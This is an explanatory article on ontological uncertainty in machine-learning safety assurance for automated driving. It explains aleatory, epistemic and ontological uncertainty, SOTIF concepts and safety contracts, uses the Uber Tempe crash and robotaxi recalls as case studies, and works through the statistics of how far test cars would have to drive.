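# Ontological uncertainty in machine learning: how safety assurance can treat kinds of situation absent from training

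## What is ontological uncertainty, and why does it matter for safety?

Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the world, both in a model and among the people who built it. The name comes from ontology, the study of what exists. Safety engineers use the term mostly for systems that rely on machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For example, developers might build a car with a camera and a program that recognises cars and pedestrians, assuming that the car will meet only these two kinds of object. If a deer walks onto the road, the program has no category for it, and the developers have no plan for it.

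Gansch and Adee (2023), researchers at the German engineering company and car-parts supplier Bosch, use a camera of this kind as an example in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*. They don't name the third object, but it could be a deer.

### How a classifier gets its categories

The camera program is a classifier, which takes in an image and returns one entry from a list of categories. Its developers collect images, often many thousands, and people label each one, for example as "car" or "pedestrian". Training then sets the program's many adjustable values. A training procedure runs an image through the program, compares the result with the label, and adjusts the values so that the right label scores a little higher next time. After enough repetitions, the program also gives the right label to most images that were not used in training. To measure this, developers hold back some of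 the labelled images, called the test set, until training is over. They usually report the classifier's accuracy as the share of the test set it labels correctly.

The developers of a system choose its list of labels. They have to decide whether a delivery van is a car, whether a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian and whether cyclists need their own label. The answers depend on what the system is for, how much labelling the project can pay for and what the developers expect to see on the road, so another team could divide the same street into forty categories. The list stays fixed during training, which can make the classifier better at telling cars from pedestrians but cannot add a label.

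When a deer appears, the classifier scores each entry on its list and returns the one with the highest score, as it does for every image. Gansch and Adee's list also contains the entry "none", which in the rest of the car's system means that there is nothing to brake for. That makes "none" an unsafe answer for a deer, even though no other entry fits.

### Two planets, and a third

To distinguish ontological uncertainty from more familiar kinds, Gansch and Adee imagine a universe that contains only two planets. Each planet's mass is spread evenly, so an observer can treat it as a point. The observer could model this universe with Newton's laws, using the planets' positions and velocities at one moment to calculate their positions at every later moment. The observer could also build a statistical model by repeatedly recording where the planets are and estimating from the record how likely a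 planet is to be in a given region of space.

In the statistical model, a planet's exact position at a given instant is random. This randomness is called aleatory uncertainty (*alea* is Latin for dice). More observations make the probabilities more precise but never give a definite position. Gansch and Adee stress that the randomness depends on the model as well as on the planets, because the Newtonian model of the same two bodies has none. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives two examples of aleatory uncertainty in driving, a pedestrian who appears in the lane without warning and a brake system that fails.

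Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that the modeller is aware of. Suppose the planets are lumpy. Newton's laws still hold, but a model that treats the planets as points gives slightly wrong orbits. The observer can correct the model by adding up the pull of every part of each planet, if she knows how their mass is distributed. The statistical model also has epistemic uncertainty, because a finite record gives only approximate probabilities, which more observations would refine. In both cases, she knows which quantity she has measured badly and what kind of work would improve it.

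Now the planets begin to move in a way that is inconsistent with both models, because a third planet is pulling on them. All earlier observations had fitted a universe of two planets, so nobody had reason to suspect a third. A finer map of the two planets' mass or a longer list of their past positions would not help. The observer has to rebuild both models to include the third planet. Before this discovery, the possibility of such a planet was ontological uncertainty. Ontological uncertainties are popularly called "unknown unknowns", a phrase that people in American defence procurement already used in the 1960s.

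A pack of cards is a more everyday example. A player who draws from a shuffled standard pack faces only chance. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that an unknown pack may lack cards, hold duplicates or include jokers. A player who knows that the pack may not be standard has epistemic uncertainty, and can reduce it by looking through the cards. A player who never doubted that the pack was standard, and draws a joker, is in the same position as the observer with the third planet.

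Many writers use only two classes, aleatory and epistemic, and would count the third planet as an extreme gap in knowledge. Gansch and Adee concede that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness, and they treat the observer's surprise at new behaviour as a sign of the difference. They point to conditional entropy, H(S | M), as a formal expression of surprise. It is the average amount of information about the system S that someone who has the model M still lacks. Calculating it requires a probability for every state the system can be in, and any such list would omit an unsuspected planet, so the formula expresses the idea but doesn't provide a way to measure it.

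The practical argument for treating ontological uncertainty as a separate class is stronger. Further observation and tuning reduce epistemic uncertainty, but addressing ontological uncertainty requires studying the domain afresh and extending the model.

### The same distinctions on the road

Gansch and Adee carry the three types over to the camera with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which tables give the probability of one quantity's values for each value of another. The network starts with the object that is really on the road: a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with 0.3, something unknown with 0.1. These proportions are the aleatory part. A table then gives the probability of each report from the classifier:

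| Classifier's report | If the object is a car | If it is a pedestrian | If it is something unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Car" | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0 |
| "Pedestrian" | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "Car or pedestrian" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| "None" | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.7 |

The classifier never actually returns "car or pedestrian". That row holds the probability that the analysts cannot divide between the two labels, and it represents their epistemic uncertainty about how well the classifier performs. The column for unknown objects represents the ontological uncertainty. (Its entries add up to 0.9 where they should add up to 1, evidently a slip.)

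With these invented figures, the classifier outputs "none" for a real car or pedestrian in 0.9 × 0.045, or about 4 per cent, of all encounters, and for an unknown object in 0.1 × 0.7, or 7 per cent. Unknown objects would thus account for more than six in ten of the objects it misses, although they make up only a tenth of encounters.

The category "unknown" exists only in the analysts' network, not in the model inside the camera system. The analysts suspected that there were other objects but didn't know which. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a report on the safety and regulation of automated driving, concludes that, in general, this kind of uncertainty has to be resolved from outside the system. The report lists it separately from doubts about the specification of safe behaviour and about the performance of components.

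### The vocabulary of safety assurance

Assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that a system is safe. For road vehicles, much of its vocabulary comes from ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022). The standard starts from the premise that a vehicle can behave dangerously even when no part of it has a fault, for instance because it fails to perceive its surroundings correctly. In the deer example, the car drives on even though the camera works and the program runs as its developers wrote it. ISO adds that this problem matters particularly for functions that use machine learning.

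A hazard is a potential source of harm that the vehicle's behaviour causes, such as a car that does not slow down for an animal in its lane. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to operate, such as city streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h. ISO notes that "designed" in this term means "specified". Because people write the ODD, they can leave deer out of it as easily as they can leave deer out of a list of labels.

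A triggering condition is something in the environment that exposes a weakness of the system and can lead to hazardous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a driver-assistance system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The triggering condition is a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane on a curved road. The weakness does no harm until the system encounters that combination. ISO's example is an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle in front and stops the car on a highway.

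ISO 21448 explains a hazard through hazardous behaviour, but *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) shows that any attempt to define hazardous behaviour from the standard's other terms leads back to hazards and triggering conditions. To avoid this circularity, engineers have to set a physical limit themselves, such as a minimum distance to the vehicle in front, and count behaviour that violates it as hazardous.

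Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. It never reaches zero, and the usual requirement is that it not be unreasonable. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) ties what counts as unreasonable to the moral standards of the society in which the vehicle drives. Engineers can at least try to estimate how much a known weakness adds to residual risk, but their estimate leaves out the risk from unseen kinds, which are categories of object, event or situation missing from both the training data and the developers' description of the domain.

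A safety case brings all this together in a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. According to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), collecting the evidence a project has produced is no longer enough to release an automated vehicle, and regulation and standards call for an explicit argument. For the camera car, the safety case might include the claim that the car detects every road user in time, with the test-set results as evidence. This claim would rest on the assumption that road users are cars or pedestrians. The deer makes that assumption false without changing the test-set results.

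### Known and unknown scenarios

A scenario, in this vocabulary, is a stretch of traffic over time, with its surroundings, the actors in it and what they do. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know them and by whether they cause hazardous behaviour, a division that *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) sets out in plain terms. For the camera car the four groups might look like this:

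| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian waits at a crossing in daylight and the classifier recognises her. | Low sun shines into the camera, and the developers have found that the classifier then misses pedestrians. |
| **Unknown** | A deer grazes in a field beside the road. | A deer stands in the lane. |

Developers can work on the low-sun problem directly, by changing the camera or keeping the car off the road at that hour. For unknown hazardous scenarios, the standard calls for an argument that the risk is low enough. The standard includes a diagram that shows these groups of scenarios as areas. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, caution that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One unknown scenario that occurs on every commute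 can carry more risk than a thousand that almost never occur.

Some unknown scenarios contain only kinds of things that the training data covers. Developers may never have considered a pedestrian with a large umbrella stepping out from behind a van at dusk, yet pedestrians, umbrellas, vans and dusk may all be in the training data. Burton and McDermid link unknown triggering conditions in general to ontological uncertainty, and they regard complex interactions between the environment and the system's state as the hardest of these to predict. A team that varies the elements it has already listed may come across the umbrella scenario, but it won't come across a deer unless someone adds deer to the list.

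### Open environments and injury

A chess program works in a closed world because the rules fix every piece and every legal move. A self-driving car works in what engineers call an open context, where no rules fix what may appear on the road. Gansch and Adee hold that developers of an autonomous system in an open context can never completely disregard ontological uncertainty. How much harm an error does depends on how the system is used. If a phone app has no category for deer and files a photo of one under "cars", its owner loses a few seconds. Burton and McDermid are concerned with machines that act physically in open and changing surroundings, such as automated vehicles, robots and medical devices, whose malfunctions can severely harm people.

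An incident in Las Vegas on 20 June 2026 shows the difficulty in driving. An empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene that nobody had yet closed off with cones. According to The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*, the car braked hard while trying to steer away and stopped, and a remote employee instructed it to reverse. Nobody was hurt. The recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), attributes the problem to software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Smoke is neither a vehicle nor a person, has no firm outline, and can hide vehicles and people.

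It is less clear whether smoke was an unseen kind of situation for Zoox. The company called the incident the only event of its kind, but by the time of the recall the head of NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, had complained of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles that drove into emergency scenes and failed to recognise smoke and flares. After such a complaint the whole industry knows about smoke, and the remaining question is how well the software handles it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the recall of all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles after robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Both problems were familiar from the start, since human drivers learn about lane closures and police signals before their driving test.

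Suppose that in 2018 a hospital trained a classifier to sort chest X-rays into a fixed list of findings, such as pneumonia, tuberculosis, fluid around the lungs and normal. Two years later, patients with COVID-19 arrive. The training data contain no images of the disease, and the list has no label for it. No doctor could have proposed one, because nobody knew of the disease in 2018. The classifier would still return one of the listed findings. For many of these patients, "pneumonia" would be correct but incomplete, and staff who relied on that answer alone would have no reason to isolate them.

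## How does it differ from specification and technical uncertainty?

If the camera car hits a deer, its makers have to find the cause before they can fix it. They may have described the road incompletely, trained a poor detector, or trusted a flawed safety argument. Burton and McDermid call the doubt in these cases specification, technical and assurance uncertainty, respectively. These terms classify a doubt by where it lies, whereas "ontological" describes how little anyone knows about it, so a single gap can be both specification and ontological uncertainty.

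### Where the doubt lies

Specification uncertainty is doubt about whether the developers have defined safe behaviour and the operational design domain correctly and completely. Burton and McDermid include in it the criteria for acceptable risk and the domain description that developers use to judge whether their training and test data are complete. People can also disagree about what a car should do. Braking for every unclear shape protects pedestrians but makes rear-end collisions more likely, and a manufacturer and a regulator may weigh these dangers differently.

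Technical uncertainty is doubt about how the sensors, models and actuators (the parts that steer and brake) will perform. A camera may capture less detail in fog, a trained model may give different outputs for two similar images, and an error in one part can affect every later step. Burton and McDermid also include a system's unpredictable reaction to events it has not met before. The deer is therefore an example of technical uncertainty as well as of specification uncertainty, which arose because the developers left deer out of their description of the domain.

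Assurance uncertainty is doubt about whether the safety argument is complete and valid. The evidence may be weak, the reasoning may be missing a step, or the streets may change after release. Doubts about the specification or the components also weaken the argument, because it relies on both.

Burton and McDermid describe how a regulator could use these distinctions. Suppose automated cars have more accidents than the target allows. If the excess comes from one manufacturer, the regulator might work with that company to reduce assurance uncertainty. If it affects all makes equally, the regulator might conclude that the problem is specification uncertainty and revise the technical rules.

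A formula in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) makes the three places more exact. Let M be the trained model and i an input, such as an image. A(i) is true if the input satisfies the developers' assumptions about the domain, and G(i, M(i)) is true if the model's output for that input meets the safety requirements. The model fulfils its "safety contract" if, for every input i,

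A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

where the arrow means "implies". Some errors always remain in practice, so developers ask only that failures be rare enough among the inputs that satisfy A. In these terms, doubt about A and G is specification uncertainty and doubt about M is technical uncertainty. Developers can estimate the failure rate only from the inputs they have tested. Assurance uncertainty includes not knowing how far that estimate is from the rate in real use.

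Whether a gap lies in the specification or in the model can depend on how the developers word the contract. Suppose they haven't thought of deer, and A states that every object on the road is a car or a pedestrian. An image of a deer makes A false, and an implication with a false first part counts as true, so the car can hit the deer without breaking the contract. The gap is then in the specification. If the developers had instead allowed any object in A and required in G that the car detect every obstacle, which they could also do without thinking of deer, the same collision would break the contract and the fault would lie in the model.

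### How much anyone knows

Burton and McDermid's report has a separate list that classifies uncertainty by what people know. Statistical uncertainty is doubt that people can express in numbers, for instance as a probability distribution. With scenario uncertainty, people can describe what might happen but lack the statistics to estimate how likely it is. The last kind is ontological uncertainty, which Burton and McDermid extend to the assurance work, so the people who check the system are also unaware of the gap.

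They give the two lists one after the other and don't combine them. Burton (2022), in *Safety assurance under uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides, makes the structure clearer by heading one list "location" and the other "levels". His locations are the environment, the system's goals, its models, its functions and its resources, so there is more than one way to divide up the places where doubt can lie. With specification, technical and assurance uncertainty as the rows, the camera car might give these examples:

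| | Statistical | Scenario | Ontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | The developers have counted how often cyclists use the streets in the domain, within a margin of error. | A police officer may wave the car through a red light. Nobody has decided what it should do or knows how often this happens. | Nobody has thought of animals, so the description of the domain leaves out deer. |
| **Technical** | In tests, the classifier misses between 3 and 5 per cent of pedestrians at night. | Low sun could blind the camera, but nobody has measured how often. | The polished side of a tanker reflects the road and looks like open road to the camera. Nobody suspects this. |
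| **Assurance** | The test set is finite, so the measured failure rate has a confidence interval. | Electric scooters may spread after release and make the test results out of date. | Every test drive ended before dusk, when the deer come out. Nobody has noticed that this matters. |

No team could fill in the right-hand column for itself, because once a developer writes "deer" there, the deer becomes a scenario without statistics and belongs in the middle column. The examples in the right-hand column work only because the reader knows of situations that the imaginary team does not.

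The columns also require different tools. Burton notes that calculating uncertainty at runtime and passing the result from one component to the next works only for statistical uncertainty. A car can slow down when its estimate of a pedestrian's position becomes less precise, but it has no such estimate for a tanker it mistakes for open road.

### The gap between intention and specification

The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. It arises when their intentions, which are often implicit and ambiguous, cover more than the specification. The makers of the camera car specified only cars and pedestrians, but they presumably want it to avoid hitting anything that matters, including things they didn't think of, such as deer.

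Burton and McDermid trace the gap to three causes: the complexity and unpredictability of the environment, the same properties in the system itself, especially when it interacts with other machines and people, and the transfer of decisions from a person to a machine. For example, a human driver who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow it, and her employer doesn't have to write this down. An automated car will lack this expectation unless its developers provide for it.

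Machine learning makes omissions from a specification harder to notice. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* treats the chosen datasets as an implicit specification, so if the images contain no deer, the specification omits deer without anyone deciding to leave them out.

The semantic gap and ontological uncertainty overlap but are not the same. A team may know that it has no rule for police signals, in which case there is a semantic gap but no ignorance. The tanker case involves ignorance about the camera but no semantic gap, because the developers intended the car to detect every obstacle and specified exactly that.

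The gap also has moral and legal consequences. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) discusses it alongside a responsibility gap, where the normal conditions for holding a person morally responsible for harm are missing, and a liability gap, where the normal conditions for compensating victims are missing. If nobody thought of deer, it is hard to identify a person who made the wrong decision about them.

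### Earlier classifications

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) called measurable doubt "risk" and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* summarizes his scheme in terms of possible futures. A person deciding under risk knows the possible futures and their probabilities, while a person deciding under uncertainty knows only the possible futures. Safety assurance tries to turn decisions under uncertainty into decisions under risk. A kind of situation absent from training fits neither description, because it is missing from the list of possible futures.

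The same paper draws on Lovell, who in 1995 sorted uncertainty by its source: the world, the evidence about it, or the decision-maker. For the camera car, these might be unpredictable traffic, a blurred image and a program with a faulty model of the road. Lovell's sources resemble Burton's locations. Lovell includes incomplete mental models among the decision-maker's problems, and a team's failure to consider deer would belong in that group.

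Dow's scheme of 2012 comes closer to the question of how much anyone knows. She held that a probability is measurable only if people know for certain what the possible outcomes are, and also know the structure that produces them. Her first four levels describe increasingly basic doubts:

| Level | What the doubt concerns | Example: testing the classifier on 10,000 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomness in the world, measured by its variance | Pedestrians differ, so any single encounter may go wrong. |
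| 2 | The degree of belief p that a claim deserves on the evidence; the uncertainty is 1 − p | How strongly do the results support a miss rate below 1 per cent? |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete | Did the test include enough pedestrians at night? |
| 4 | The structure of the system that produces the outcomes | Is "car or pedestrian" the right way to divide up road users? |

Collecting more images of pedestrians can resolve the question at level 2, and choosing the images better can resolve the one at level 3, but neither would resolve the question at level 4.

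Bradley and Drechsler, in *Types of uncertainty* (2014), grade uncertainty by how hard it is to make a judgement. Under certainty, people have full knowledge. Under mild uncertainty, they have enough information to make a precise judgement, such as a probability. Under severe uncertainty, they can make only a partial or imprecise judgement, and under ignorance, they can make none. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* applies these grades within each of Dow's levels to assess safety arguments, and identifies ontological uncertainty with severe uncertainty or ignorance at level 4.

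Bradley and Drechsler also describe "state space uncertainty", in which a person is unsure how to list every state the world could be in. This is close to ontological uncertainty but less extreme, because someone who doubts that her list is complete suspects that something is missing. The analysts who added an entry for unknown objects to their Bayesian network had state space uncertainty, but the developers of a classifier with two labels did not, because they believed the labels were enough.

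The term "ontological uncertainty" appeared in economics before safety engineers applied it to automated driving. Lane and Maxfield (2005), in *Ontological uncertainty and innovation*, used it for uncertainty about what kinds of entities inhabit a person's world. They distinguished it from truth uncertainty, which is about whether a statement is true, and semantic uncertainty, which is about what a statement means. On the road, truth uncertainty could be about whether a pedestrian is in the lane, semantic uncertainty about whether "pedestrian" includes a person pushing a bicycle, and ontological uncertainty about what kinds of things use the road at all. Lane and Maxfield ask how innovators act under ontological uncertainty, which suggests that innovators can be aware of it. Safety engineers narrowed the term when they defined it as complete ignorance.

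### Are two types enough?

One argument against a separate ontological type is that the definition of epistemic uncertainty already covers it. Burton and McDermid define epistemic uncertainty as the inadequacy of the models people use to interpret the physical world, and a model without deer is plainly inadequate. Combining Dow's levels with grades of severity also supports this view, since it places ontological uncertainty at the far end of two scales.

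One could also object that, in ordinary speech, a person is uncertain about something only if she has thought about it, so a team that never considered deer isn't uncertain about them. This objection matters little if one accepts the broad definition that Burton takes from *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003). That definition counts any departure from an ideal of complete, deterministic knowledge as uncertainty. Burton's slides avoid the problem by calling the last level "lack of awareness".

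The argument for treating ontological uncertainty as a separate type is that it calls for different remedies. Gansch and Adee divide remedies into four groups. Prevention keeps the problem small by using a simpler system or a narrower operational design domain. Removal finds gaps in the developers' knowledge, through analysis before release or observation of vehicles in use. Tolerance makes the system able to cope with uncertainty, for example through overlapping sensors or components that output uncertainty estimates. Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty remains before the release decision. Gansch and Adee judge that tolerance can hardly deal with ontological uncertainty, because engineers can build in only the knowledge they have. They prefer removal during use, when developers can observe situations they missed.

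This is a reasonable guide but not a sharp distinction. Narrowing the domain helps against both epistemic and ontological uncertainty. Gansch and Adee also say that a system needs tolerance to cope with unforeseen scenarios, and Burton and McDermid want engineers to design systems that can absorb what nobody foresaw. For example, a radar that stops the car for any large solid object would stop it for a deer, even if its designers had considered only parked cars.

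Treating ontological uncertainty as a separate type is most useful for prompting a team to ask whether more of the data it already collects would help. More footage might include a deer, but labelers following the existing instructions would mark it as background. Whether a gap is ontological also depends on whose knowledge counts, because a deer can be unknown to the developers but familiar to everyone who lives beside the road. "Ontological" therefore better describes a team's knowledge at a given time than a permanent property of an object.

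### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

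The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", for unknown objects. It gave most objects a goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, this was normally to continue along that lane. The software predicted each such object's path from its goal and earlier positions. If it changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software assumed they would stay where they were.

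The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman, about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. Its record for her was as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
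| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and a rule for emergencies prevented the software from braking for one second. It then sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph (63 km/h).

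The clearest sign of technical uncertainty is that the software kept changing its classification of the woman, even though the sensors had detected her. But the NTSB explains the wrong label in two ways. In one passage, it says the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crossing there and the design made no provision for jaywalkers, which traces even the label to the specification. Elsewhere, it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing mid-block, and it treats the wrong label as a limitation that developers should expect. On that account, only the predicted path traces to the specification.

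The second explanation fits the described design better. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which covers the software in more detail, the system could use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict her path away from a crossing, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It could not have done this if it recognised pedestrians only at crossings.

The missing goal for jaywalkers is specification uncertainty rather than ontological uncertainty, because the design left out a scenario that people at Uber knew about. The software's model of the road contained no jaywalking, but the company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered jaywalkers. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk that it should have anticipated. The classification could still be disputed,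 because the engineers who wrote the path prediction may not have known everything that the operators knew.

A person pushing a bicycle is a better candidate for an unseen kind, because the list had entries for pedestrians and bicyclists but none for someone walking with a bicycle. Still, she combines two familiar things, and people like her are common on city streets. The problem fits Lane and Maxfield's semantic uncertainty more closely, because it concerns what the word "pedestrian" covers. Whether she was also new to the trained model depends on its training images.

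Uber's "other" category shows that its developers expected the car to meet objects missing from their list. In Bradley and Drechsler's terms, they had provided for state space uncertainty. Their mistake was in the behaviour they assigned to the category. The software treated an unknown object as stationary, and as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. This was unsafe for anything that could walk, so it too belongs under specification uncertainty.

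Uber deliberately delayed braking by one second because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator in emergencies. Doubt about false alarms is technical uncertainty, and engineers can measure how often they occur. The decision to delay braking because of them is part of the specification, though one could object that it was a trade-off and not a form of uncertainty. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software drove, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the built-in system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement.

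After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and to allow for jaywalking. Uber told the NTSB that when it ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This result comes from Uber itself, and it can't show which change made the difference because the new version included others. The quick repair also doesn't prove that the original gap was known, because developers can fix an ontological gap quickly too once an accident reveals it. The earlier trips and the operators' training are better evidence because they show what Uber knew before the crash.

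Uber's reliance on the operator is a matter of assurance uncertainty. Testing on public roads was acceptably safe only if she watched the road, but she was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or soften it. Her behaviour wasn't an unknown unknown either, since the NTSB describes long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance in people who supervise a machine that usually works.

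## Why does ordinary validation miss unseen kinds?

Before releasing a system, developers have to validate it, which means checking that it is safe enough in the conditions where people will use it. For a trained model, much of this work is running the model on labelled data and counting its errors. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes current practice as relying on measures such as recall and precision, calculated on a fixed dataset. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the model finds, and precision is the share of its "pedestrian" reports that are correct. Neither figure changes if the camera car's classifier returns "none" for a deer.

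### From the safety contract to a failure rate

Because no realistic model fulfils the safety contract, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)), for every input, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* turns it into a condition on probability. Each input counts according to how often it occurs in the operational design domain. The probability that the model meets the guarantees G when the assumptions A hold must then reach a minimum value AC, the acceptance criterion:

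P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) ≥ AC.

The weighting can greatly change the result. Suppose a model misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 2 per cent at night. If a tenth of its encounters with pedestrians happen at night, it misses 0.29 per cent overall. If half of them do, the same model misses 1.05 per cent.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* holds that nobody can ever describe these weights perfectly for something as complex as automated driving. Developers can only calculate an estimated failure rate from the inputs they have tested:

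λ_M = (tested inputs for which the output violates G) ÷ (all tested inputs).

This estimate treats every input as equally likely. "Assurance gap" is the paper's term for the difference between λ_M and the failure rate in real operation.

A test set with equal numbers of day and night encounters would give 1.05 per cent for the model above, even if only a tenth of real encounters happen at night. This mismatch does little harm because the estimate errs on the safe side, and a team that knows how much of its driving happens at night can correct it by reweighting the results. The team cannot make this correction for an unseen kind of situation, because it has no test results for that kind.

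According to Burton's *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), a pass rate would be a suitable estimate if failures were equally likely for every input and the sample were large enough, but trained models don't fail this evenly. Developers therefore need test inputs that represent the domain and can also expose failures. To choose such inputs, they need some idea of what might go wrong.

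### How an unseen kind stays out of the results

Suppose the camera car's classifier fails on a share λ of familiar objects. A share q of all the objects it meets belongs to unseen kinds, and it fails on a share f of those. Its actual failure rate is then

(1 − q)λ + qf.

With λ = 0.0001, q = 0.001 and f = 0.9, this comes to about 0.001, ten times the rate for familiar objects. A test set of only familiar objects measures λ. Adding more images of cars and pedestrians makes this measurement more precise but still leaves out the larger term, qf, because estimating q takes a different method.

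The test set might contain a deer by accident. But the labellers followed the same instructions for test and training images, so they would have marked the deer as background, making "none" the correct answer. When the classifier returns "none", this dangerous error counts as a success. In a larger test set labelled the same way, more such errors would count as successes.

If the assumptions A allow only for cars and pedestrians, even a perfect measurement of the probability would leave out collisions with deer. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* suggests loosening A during testing, to see how the model handles inputs outside the assumed domain and whether the assumptions are appropriate. This is useful, but testers still have to choose those inputs.

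Testing has the same sampling problems as training. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) explain in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that training normally aims for the smallest average error on a sample of examples. The sample may come from different conditions than those of later use. Even if the conditions match, it may contain nothing from large parts of the input space because inputs there are rare. In those parts, the model's output depends entirely on its general form and not on data. Distance from the boundary between two categories, a common measure of the model's confidence, therefore means little there.

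Varshney and Alemzadeh also object to averaging errors. Error measures usually score a mistake by the distance between the model's answer and the right one, regardless of how much the mistake harms people. In a test of 10,000 images, missing a child lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, the same as missing a paper bag.

### How far would a test car have to drive?

A road test doesn't depend on labels in this way, because a collision counts no matter what the car hit. Developers can therefore ask how far a car must drive without a collision before they can conclude that collisions are rare enough.

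*Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) draws on earlier work by Wachenfeld that treats hazardous events as a Poisson process. In such a process, events happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ collisions per kilometre, the probability of k collisions in n kilometres is

P(k) = (λn)^k e^(−λn) ÷ k!,

and the probability of no collision at all is e^(−λn).

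Suppose a car completes n kilometres without a collision. A high collision rate would make this result unlikely, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which its probability falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If the target is at least 3.85 million km between collisions, the car has to drive about three times that far, or roughly 11.5 million km, without a collision. A hundred cars each covering 400 km a day would need more than nine months.

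A stricter test requires more driving. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives the required distance as proportional to −ln(α), where α is the accepted chance of passing a car whose rate is only just too high. Lowering α from 5 per cent to 0.01 per cent raises −ln(α) from about 3 to about 9.2, which would raise the distance to about 35 million km.

A car that is safer than the target requires can still fail the test. If it averages one collision in 11.5 million km, it is three times as safe as required, but it has only a 37 per cent chance of finishing the test without a collision. If it has one collision, the same method requires about 18.3 million km in total.

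Deaths are much rarer than collisions, so the test distances required become impractical. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, estimated them at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone cannot provide the evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes combining the distance driven with what developers already know about a car, in a way that guards against over-optimism. It still finds some targets too high to verify in practice.

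The calculation also rests on several assumptions:

- Collisions happen independently and at a constant rate.
- The car stays the same. Strictly, the count starts again after every software update.
- The roads, weather, traffic and times of day in the test match those of later use, both in kind and in proportion.
- The world doesn't change after the test, for example through a new type of vehicle.
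- If a safety driver takes over, the testers can tell whether the car would have had a collision without her.

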